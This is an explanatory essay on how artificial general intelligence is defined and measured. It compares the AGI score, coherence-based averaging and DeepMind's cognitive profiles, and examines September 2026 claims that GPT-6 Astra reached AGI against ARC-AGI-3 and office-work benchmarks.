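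Other tasks come with examples but no fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade them by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this a strength, since a company cannot just train its model on the answers, and testers can switch to better tests as they appear. The drawback is that two careful graders could give the same model different scores. Together, the pass marks also set a demanding standard. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a full score represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a university degree implies.

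### How the averaging rule decides the result

The AGI score is the arithmetic mean of the ten domain scores, so a complete failure in one domain lowers it by at most 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with no long-term memory could still score 90%, yet would be "functionally impaired by a form of 'amnesia'". They compare the mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, and recommend publishing the ten domain scores alongside the total.

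If the weakest part limits the whole, an arithmetic mean is an odd way to combine the parts. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces it with the generalised mean, a family of averages that includes the arithmetic mean as one case:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores, n is the number of domains, and p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p falls towards 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more, and as p falls further the result approaches the lowest score.

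A system that scores 0.9 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth has an arithmetic mean of (9 × 0.9 + 0) ÷ 10 = 0.81. Its generalized mean with p = 0.5 is 0.73. Its geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, is 0 because one of the scores is 0. The same system can therefore appear to be about four fifths of the way to AGI or to have made no progress, depending on which mean is used.

Fourati averages the results over every value of p from −1 to 1, which corresponds to the area under a curve, rather than choosing a single value. Fourati uses the version of GPT-5's scores that adds up to 58%.

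| Model | Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Coherence-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

GPT-5's geometric mean should be exactly 0, since it scores zero for memory storage. It comes out at 16% because Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth to keep the formula from breaking down, and describes this as a minimum detectable level of competence. In the example of nine domains at 0.9, this substitution raises the geometric mean from 0 to 0.23. If Fourati had counted GPT-5's zero as 1% instead, the model's geometric mean would be 39% and its coherence-based score about 36%. Nobody has measured GPT-5's memory finely enough to say which small number should replace the zero, which only records that the model failed to reach a pass mark.

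The coherence-based score also depends heavily on the weakest domain. Fourati considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise the same. The arithmetic mean would rise by 3 points, to 61%, but the coherence-based score would more than double, to about 55%. Passing three of the memory tests would be enough to produce this jump. Fourati sees such jumps as a merit because they reward developers for fixing the worst weakness, but they also make the score a poor measure of steady progress.

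It is also unclear how finely to divide abilities before combining their scores. GPT-5 scored 70% in on-the-spot reasoning, which consists of five narrower abilities, but it scored zero on one of them. Combining those five scores with a weighted geometric mean cuts the domain score to 19%. Fourati infers that even an overall score of 24% is too generous. But almost any ability will contain a zero if testers divide it finely enough, so using such a strict rule requires a reason to stop at ten domains.

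Fourati also supports the 24% score by noting that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a successor to Chollet's puzzles, where versions of the model scored between 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved is not directly comparable with an average over ten domains. For the same reason, GPT-5's 24% is not comparable with the 67% that Fourati calculates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 17 other benchmarks. Fourati warns that no such figure measures progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

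Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses depends on the task. A system that forgets everything between sessions would struggle to manage a three-month project, even if it were very good at mathematics, but it might still write a damaging computer virus in an afternoon. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore define some dangerous kinds of AI separately, including "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a new pathogen, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could attack power grids or financial systems. Either could arrive before AGI without being revealed by either kind of average.

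### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

The framework that Google DeepMind published in March 2026 has no overall score. In it, Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier attempts, including the AGI score, for covering too little of human thought and for lacking solid comparisons with people. The framework lists ten faculties, of which eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several basic faculties at once.

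The list overlaps with the ten domains of the AGI score but divides the mind differently. It does not treat mathematics, reading and writing as separate faculties, which reduces the influence of school subjects. It does include metacognition and social cognition as separate faculties, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills over several domains. Speed, which makes up 10% of the AGI score, is measured separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

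Burnell and colleagues describe several profiles a system could have when compared with their human sample. A system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real-world work. One above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample in each faculty. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but Burnell and colleagues would still want further checks, because no sample captures everything people can do.

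Profiles still have the problem of averaging, because each faculty involves many tasks whose results testers must combine. Burnell and colleagues suggest simple aggregation or a statistical model that allows for the difficulty of each question. Either way, an average score for memory could hide a failure to remember conversations if the system remembers facts very well. Burnell and colleagues also want testers to report the uncertainty in each result, because an AI system can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

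Burnell and colleagues published profiles of three hypothetical systems, so the profiles do not show how any real model performs. A completed profile also would not show how a system tends to behave, including its willingness to take risks and its agreement with human values. These tendencies need separate tests, which Burnell and colleagues consider important for deciding whether a system is safe to release.

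### Whether human tests are valid for machines

Both frameworks borrow from research on people, and a test that works for people may measure something else in a machine. For example, people find it hard to repeat a string of digits because they forget the digits within seconds, whereas a language model still has them in its input when it answers. Aguilera Briones considers it an open question whether the adapted tests measure the same property in people and machines, and notes that evidence from human subjects cannot settle it. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) raises the stronger possibility that applying CHC theory to language models is a category error.

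The concern is serious because CHC theory is based on correlations. Psychologists trust a short reasoning test because people who do well on it usually do well on many other tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that this link may not hold for AI systems, so they treat Raven's puzzles as a direct measure of abstract reasoning rather than a sign of overall intelligence. That reply is enough to defend the definition, which requires only that a system perform as well as an educated adult on the listed abilities. But it gives up much of what makes intelligence tests useful for people, which is that they help predict performance on untested tasks.

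Krakauer looked for the correlations with AI models as the test-takers. The data covered 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but many scores were missing. Every pair of the eight benchmarks with enough results was positively correlated. For the 19 models with complete results on five of these benchmarks, a single common factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% in typical studies of people.

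AI models differ from human test-takers in ways that inflate these correlations, so the correlations may not show that machines have more general intelligence, in the psychologists' sense, than people do. Newer models are generally better than older ones on all kinds of tests, and most models learn from overlapping collections of text. Krakauer also found signs that the common factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The later figure is weak evidence because it rests on only four models. None of these results shows that a machine's abilities divide into the same ten domains as a person's.

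Burnell and colleagues offer a more modest defence of using human categories. They assess what a system can do, whatever mechanism it uses, and borrow the categories because people are the best-studied example of general intelligence. They expect some human faculties to prove irrelevant to machines, and machines to have abilities that people lack. On this view the categories are a checklist for finding gaps, which can be useful even if it doesn't describe how the machine works.

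### The choice of equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the domains equally because they want to reward breadth and do not know which abilities matter most in an AI system. They accept that other weights would be reasonable. Equal weights are not neutral, however, because how much each ability counts depends on how one divides abilities into domains.

Knowledge, literacy and mathematics together make up 30% of the AGI score and are GPT-5's best domains. If they were combined into one of eight equally weighted domains, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 47%. If the two long-term memory domains were combined instead, its score would rise to 61%. Researchers do divide abilities differently. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the ten domains to two: reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge.

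The weights affect how far a system is from AGI but not whether it has reached it, because a score of 100% requires passing everything. GPT-5 therefore falls short under any weighting that counts every domain. The choice of weights matters much more for forecasts and for claims that AI is "halfway" there. In October 2025 Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. With equal weights, a model above 95% cannot have a zero in any domain, so the forecast depends on someone solving the memory problem. Khoja and Hiscott thought this would take a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models of 2024, and that ordinary engineering would probably fix the rest.

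### Memory and tools

Developers can make up for a model's missing long-term memory by putting weeks of earlier conversation into its input or letting it search a database of saved documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these methods "capability contortions" and do not accept them as long-term memory. Long inputs take a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention and become impractical for work that builds up over weeks. A database returns stored facts, but in their view it cannot replace a memory that changes with experience. One solution they suggest is a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

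An obvious objection is that people aren't considered less intelligent for using diaries and filing cabinets. If an assistant reliably remembers a client's instructions from last month, the client has little reason to care where it stored them. The ban on external tools also has an exception, which lets models search the internet for the point on current affairs. It is less clear how the ban applies to a built-in notebook that the model writes in during one session and reads in the next.

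Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use and outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They admit that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. Because internet access would turn a test of historical knowledge into a test of searching, they would decide which tools to allow for each task and give human participants the same ones. An assistant with a good built-in notebook could therefore do well on memory under DeepMind's framework but score zero for memory storage from a grader who counts the notebook as an external tool.

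## One model judged by many definitions

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within three days, the company's president and the head of its main chip supplier had both said that AGI was here. Enough people have since tested or argued about the model that its results can be compared with several rival definitions.

### What OpenAI and Nvidia claimed

At a briefing before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026). Asked whether Astra could mark the arrival of AGI, he replied, "I think it might be about this model", and he ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

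OpenAI made no formal declaration of AGI. When a reporter asked Brockman whether this was one, he said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean AGI had become a marketing term. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, does not call the model AGI. Brockman was also less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, where he described AGI as "almost this blurry thing" and thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

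Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X on 6 September that "AGI has arrived." He noted that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*), and he promised 400,000 more processors. Nvidia profits from such orders, so Huang had a commercial reason to link its chips to AGI. On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

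Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed the term shortly before the launch in a podcast interview, Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", while suggesting that it was "sort of" here. An article on the Chinese site Huxiu reports that he only came close to calling it an irrelevant marketing term. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports that, at a preview for customers, he said he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing".

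Altman therefore emphasised invention, while Brockman pointed reporters to Astra's skill at operating a computer. The AGI Society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Much of the public case for Astra rested on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of the puzzles that Chollet designed to measure learning. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so a player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a solution. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, recruited about 500 members of the public to play. Its human baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who finished. A player who needs fewer actions has learned the game from less experience.

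A few months earlier, leading models could barely play the games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games.

The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard setup, which is the same for every company's models. In this setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes as the game goes on. The 99.9% comes from a setup that uses OpenAI's own developer features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

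Most of the gap therefore seems to come from memory. With its earlier work preserved, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. However, any developer can use the same features. Human players also remember their previous moves, so the higher score is arguably the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize will publish both kinds of score, but believes that an AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup too.

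Comparing scores from different setups is harder to defend. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard setup. Astra scored 62.7% in that setup, which is still a very large improvement. The Next Web also reports that Fortune found five figures in the launch post had changed after publication. Astra's listed hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points from run to run.

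Astra also learned the games quickly. At maximum effort with its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. Still, ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. When it launched the test, it had warned that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

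Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores from November 2026 of 99.09% for a version of Google's Gemini 4 and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, as well as 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. Anyone who treats Astra's score as proof of AGI would have to say that at least three companies have built it.

### Office and professional work

Astra did much worse on tests that resemble ordinary jobs. OpenAI reported scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam (complex professional tasks), 41.4% on AutomationBench (office processes) and 40.9% on the company's internal data science tasks. All of these were improvements, and the AutomationBench score had more than doubled from 18.1%. However, the launch tables compare Astra only with other AI models, so they do not show whether an office worker would have done better.

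OpenAI's test of economically valuable work, GDPval, compares a model's output with professionals' work. TechRepublic noticed that the company had left it out of the launch materials. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same score as GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reports that Astra improved in the firm's test of long projects but got worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic value.

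Rankings also change from one test to the next. The Next Web reports that Astra is five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index, but in OpenAI's launch results Astra beat Fable 5.1 on AutomationBench by 41.4% to 31.4%. A general index may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model does office work.

### Applying the definitions

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, responded to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus pointed instead to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had drawn up for a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. The table includes their list alongside three of the earlier definitions.

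| Definition | What it requires | Verdict on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | High autonomy, and outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not met on a strict reading, otherwise unproven |
| Levels of AGI: Emerging | Matching an unskilled person, or doing somewhat better, at a wide range of non-physical tasks | Met |
| Levels of AGI: Competent | Matching the median skilled adult at most of those tasks | Untested, but plausible |
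| Levels of AGI: Superhuman | Outperforming everyone at most of those tasks | Not met |
| Skill learning | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | Met in the ARC-AGI-3 games, untested elsewhere |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | Completing at least eight of the ten | Untested as a set |

**The economic definition.** Nothing OpenAI published at launch shows that Astra meets this definition. The model scored less than half on AutomationBench, and the company left out GDPval, which would have compared it with professionals. OpenAI also designed Astra to wait for the user's input on consequential decisions, so on a strict reading of the charter it is not "highly autonomous". The best counterargument is that the charter's wording allows Astra to be compared on cost as well as quality. Brockman argued at the briefing that customers care about the price per task, but nobody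 has shown that Astra is already better value for most of the economy's work.

Brockman's claim is easier to defend under OpenAI's looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked Information Age, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" Until OpenAI answers those questions, no result could confirm or refute the claim.

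**Levels of AGI.** Astra easily reaches the Emerging level, where Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023. To rate it as Competent, testers would have to compare it with skilled adults across a broad range of tasks. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, accepts that AGI has arrived but calls it "just barely competent", which seems a reasonable guess at Astra's overall level. But Astra's abilities are very uneven. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and OpenAI rated its hacking ability as "critical". A security official would learn very little about what the model could do from an overall rating of Competent.

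**Skill learning.** ARC Prize's definition of AGI is the one that Astra comes closest to meeting. The remaining doubt is partly about whether ARC-AGI-3 tests a wide enough range of abilities. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that it "measures a very specific part of AGI". He was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

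It is also unclear what Astra knew before it started. Chollet's formula divides skill by both prior knowledge and experience, but counting actions measures only the experience gained during the game. ARC Prize limits the advantage of prior knowledge by building the games from basic ideas that everyone has. That would not satisfy Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, who told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to consume the entire internet first and would learn better than people do from much less reading.

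Marcus and Brundage's list of ten tasks mixes ordinary abilities with exceptional ones. The ordinary tasks include following the plot of a new film or novel, learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours, and writing a short biography without inventing facts. Others are professional, such as drafting a legal brief without inventing cases, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translating mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. The last three are writing a Pulitzer-level book, writing an Oscar-level screenplay, and making a Nobel-level discovery. A system must complete eight of the ten tasks, so it would need to complete at least one of these three.

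Hardly anyone could pass such a test. Forrester similarly argues that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and criticises Marcus for switching to them after he had helped to develop the AGI score, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult. However, Marcus and Brundage presented eight successes as strong evidence of generality, and a system could fail the test and still be general in some weaker sense.

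There is evidence on some of the tasks. Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it could learn many video games, although commercial games are far more complicated. Its 51% hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark suggests that it may get facts wrong in the biographies, though its predecessor's rate was 92%. In mathematics, Astra helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240.

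OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That would be a much bigger discovery, but a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra then translated it into a form that a computer could check. The AGI Society uses this case to warn against crediting one system with the work of several. The same caution applies to a company that claims AGI based on its whole range of models.

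### Earlier announcements

By some definitions, AGI existed years before the announcements of September 2026. In 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig declared that AGI had arrived, on the grounds that language models could do many things their developers had not trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that general ability comes with it.

Human brains separate language from reasoning, since people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models do not cleanly separate the two. His claim is about the range of things a model can attempt, so Astra's poor results on office work do not count against it, and its success at ARC-AGI-3 adds little support.

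Huang's standard has changed. In 2024 he said that AI might achieve AGI within five years if the term meant passing almost any exam written for people, according to the Huxiu article. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about a different test, whether an AI could start a technology business and build it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said that AGI had already been achieved, Fortune (2026) reported. He has also called the AGI milestone senseless, according to TechSpot. Between his March and September announcements, the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to nearly 100%. He said much the same thing both times, which suggests that his claims did not depend on the ability that test measures.

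Altman has repeatedly come close to declaring that AGI has been achieved, then backed away. On a podcast in December 2025, he suggested AGI might have gone by unnoticed because nobody had defined it, Windows Central reported. A few months later he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". Within days he called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said AGI would still need "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs", according to TechYes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* (2026). In July he said "we are now, like, in the singularity". Gizmodo noted that he had dismissed AGI as "not a super useful term" earlier in the year, when OpenAI's competitors were advancing, and suspected that the term became useful again once the company had its own model to promote.

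Experts who rejected the September claims did so for different reasons. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", which leaves open that better evidence could settle the matter. Johnson also said that Astra had not achieved AGI on the public evidence, but his reason was that there is no stable definition to judge it by. Goertzel, who has used the model, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark.

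Siegler was more interested in how OpenAI had trained Astra. Earlier models played a significant part in supervising the training, a first for the company. He argued that if that kind of work accelerates, it will matter far more than any declaration of AGI, because it could lead to AI that improves itself.

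## Is the term too vague to be useful?

Critics often call the term AGI "vague", but they use that word for four different problems. A term can have borderline cases, as "bald" does, because no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. It can be ambiguous, as "bank" is, because it has several meanings. It can be contested, as "fair" is, when people who understand it apply it differently because their values differ. Or it can be incoherent, as "the largest whole number" is, because nothing could satisfy it. Only incoherence would be a reason to abandon a term for every purpose.

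### Borderline cases

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best reason to worry about borderline cases. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), they argue that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold, and that AI's effects will depend on its gradual spread through society rather than on sudden breakthroughs. Suppose a model can do 70% of office tasks as well as a skilled worker, and the share rises by one percentage point a month. If AGI means doing "most" tasks, it has already arrived if "most" means half, but is twenty months away if "most" means 90%. Under either definition, the model will be only slightly more capable in the month it crosses the threshold than in the month before.

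An unclear goal is also a problem for researchers. "The problem is that we don't know what we want," the computer scientist Arseny Moskvichev says in the Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that framing a hypothesis in terms of AGI makes it harder to work out what scientists are claiming.

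Yet many useful concepts have borderline cases. People mature gradually, so legislatures pick an age, such as 18, at which a person becomes an adult. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, but courts can apply it. Hendrycks and colleagues did something similar when they set the threshold for AGI at a score of 100%.

Narayanan and Kapoor would not be satisfied by a precise threshold for AGI, however, because they doubt that crossing it would have any special effect. No definition can settle whether they are right. Night is very different from day even though dusk has no exact beginning. Similarly, AI that automates its own development could change the world abruptly even if nobody could say exactly when it began.

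### Several meanings

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related concepts. Her main complaint is that people use the term for different abilities, from doing paid work to learning new skills.

Toner accepts that these differences once hardly mattered. In the early 2000s, AI systems could recognise postcodes or detect credit card fraud, and "AGI" was a helpful term for something far more capable. If AI had then progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, it might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Progress was jagged instead, so today's best systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others', as the arguments over GPT-6 Astra showed.

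Toner thinks the term stopped being useful as early as 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but below human level in most ways. She imagines three people who believe they mean the same thing by AGI. One means OpenAI's 2025 model o3 with access to tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without humans, and the third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness. If all three told a minister that AGI was five years away, the minister would wrongly think they agreed.

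Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, offers a more favourable comparison, with a group driving to the Bay Area in California. In Chicago, "the Bay Area" is a good enough direction for everyone in the car, but forty miles out, those who want San Francisco and those who want San Jose need different roads. On this view, growing disagreement about AGI is a sign of progress and does not show that AGI was imaginary.

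Toner would agree with much of this, since she also thinks the term worked well from a distance. The main question is how far apart the possible destinations are. San Francisco and San Jose are about an hour apart, so a wrong turn wastes little time. If AI abilities remain jagged, systems could meet different definitions of AGI years apart, and each could bring different dangers. Irving's comparison is therefore a better argument for using the term in the past than for using it now, because more specific terms become more useful as AGI gets closer.

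### Disputed values

Even people who define AGI clearly may disagree about which definition deserves the name. Aguilera Briones explains this with an idea from the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who argued that some concepts in politics, art and morality are "essentially contested". To call something a work of art is partly to praise it, so people with different tastes will keep disagreeing about whether it is one, however much they learn about it. Calling something intelligent also praises it, though Aguilera Briones does not claim that intelligence meets all of Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept.

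*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) identifies some of the assumptions people disagree about. Many accounts of AGI require a system to be good at everything, although no individual person is. Whether anyone should want such a machine is a separate question. Accounts also differ on whether intelligence belongs to an isolated individual. A hospital, for example, relies on both a radiologist who spots tumours and a nurse who calms frightened patients. Anyone who designs a test of general intelligence must decide how much each skill counts, and they cannot settle that by measuring a machine.

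Choices of this kind are common in social statistics. Governments disagree about what counts as poverty, but once they choose an income line, the number of people below it is a matter of fact. Many questions about AI risk do not involve the disputed values. For example, whether a model can help someone make a pathogen does not depend on whether that skill deserves to be called intelligence. Aguilera Briones accepts that research on how AI systems behave can continue without the label.

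### Whether anything could be general

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, thinks the concept makes no sense. "There is no such thing as general intelligence," he said on a podcast in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised.

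*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, sets out the case in full. Evolution made people good at what their survival required, such as moving around and understanding what they see. They are poor at many other things, including chess, where they cannot remember enough positions to search far ahead. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player ever, seems good at chess only compared with other people, since computers beat him easily. On this account, people feel that their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

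Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also called it amazing that people who evolved to hunt and gather had invented chess at all. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

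Neither standard is much use for judging a machine, because almost anything looks capable given unlimited time and memory, and nothing can handle every possible problem. In ordinary speech, "general" means something in between. A general hospital is called general because it treats a wide range of illnesses, even though it cannot treat all of them.

Goldfeder and colleagues also list seven definitions of AGI or intelligence and reject them all. The wording of OpenAI's charter appears twice, rejected once as inconsistent and once as impossible to assess. They call four definitions inconsistent, including the one behind the AGI score, mainly because each uses the word "general" for a limited set of abilities. This is an objection to the name, since a machine could match a well-educated adult in every respect whether or not the adult's abilities count as general.

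They reject only two definitions as impossible to satisfy: Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence and the one in Levels of AGI. They rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every possible problem. Suppose a machine has seen the digits 1, 1, 1 and must guess whether the next is 0 or 1. If all sequences are equally likely, a guess of 1 is right half the time, and no other method can do better.

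The theorem gives this result because it treats all problems as equally likely. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple patterns, so a guess of 1 would improve a machine's score on their measure. Their measure also has no pass mark that a machine might be unable to reach. Morris and colleagues require only the ability to do a wide range of non-physical tasks. The theorem therefore does not show that either definition is incoherent.

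Melanie Mitchell doubts both the word "general" and the idea of intelligence behind the term. In Science Friday's *'Artificial General Intelligence' Is Apparently Coming. What Is It?* (2025), she called intelligence an "umbrella term" for many abilities. In her 2024 essay *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, she wrote that most cognitive scientists see it as a mixture of general and specialised abilities that suit a particular environment. Much of intelligence also depends on having a body, emotions and other people to learn from. If intelligence is not a quantity on a single scale, it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to be a million times more intelligent than a person. Mitchell also doubts that a machine could easily make itself more intelligent by rewriting its software, just as people cannot easily redesign their brains.

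Others who study natural intelligence share some of her doubts. In spring 2026 she helped convene a working group of neuroscientists, psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers. The Santa Fe Institute's *Looking at AGI through the lens of natural intelligence* (2026) reports that they disagreed on some points but agreed that discussions of AGI often use a conception of intelligence that their own fields do not focus on. Krakauer notes that psychologists who study mental testing have a definition of general intelligence, which people debating AI have largely ignored. But that definition describes a pattern in many people's test scores, so it cannot be used to determine whether a single machine is general.

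Bowen Xu, an AGI researcher who translated Mitchell's essay into Chinese, replied that "general" originally meant "general-purpose" rather than built for one field. A system could learn from a particular body and particular experiences and still have a general method for mastering new subjects. Building such a system is a coherent goal even if intelligence has no single scale. Mitchell's argument counts more against predictions that treat intelligence as a single quantity a machine could keep increasing than against worries about specific skills, such as skill at AI research.

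*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that the phrase "human-level intelligence" leaves open which people, tasks and resources to compare. But this shows only that the phrase is incomplete. People who fill in these details differently get different definitions, so the objection is another case of the ambiguity problem.

Some critics argue that AGI is impossible, which is different from arguing that the concept is incoherent. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) argues that human intelligence comes from a complex system whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture. Such systems keep changing, so patterns in past data may not hold in future. To show how averages can mislead, Landgrebe and Smith use a repeated bet that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across many players grows by 5% a round, but a typical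 player loses about 5% a round, because one win and one loss together multiply the money by 0.9.

This argument does not show that machines cannot match people. People also learn from the past without any guarantee about the future, and a machine may equal their performance without modelling their brains. Landgrebe and Smith attribute high benchmark scores partly to test questions that leaked into training data. But leaked answers cannot explain new mathematical results, such as the bound on gaps between primes that Astra helped to prove.

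### Moving the goalposts

Defenders of AGI claims often accuse sceptics of changing the test whenever a machine passes it. The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop regarding an ability as intelligence once computers have it. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) gives the examples of chess, translation and flawless conversation, which all seemed sure signs of intelligence until machines could do them. If sceptics think this way, no system will ever satisfy them.

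Mitchell has a good answer in the case of chess. People used to believe that a machine would need general intelligence to play like a grandmaster, and Deep Blue showed that it did not. Chess was a test of general intelligence only because of that mistaken belief, so dropping it was reasonable. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* also considers the possibility that new tests reflect a better understanding of intelligence.

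Aguilera Briones distinguishes an honest revision from a moved goalpost by whether people set the threshold in advance, justify any change publicly and apply it only to future results. The successive versions of Chollet's puzzles do fairly well by this standard, although scores on different versions are not comparable. A critic does badly if they accept a test and then reject it when a machine passes, without saying what was wrong with it.

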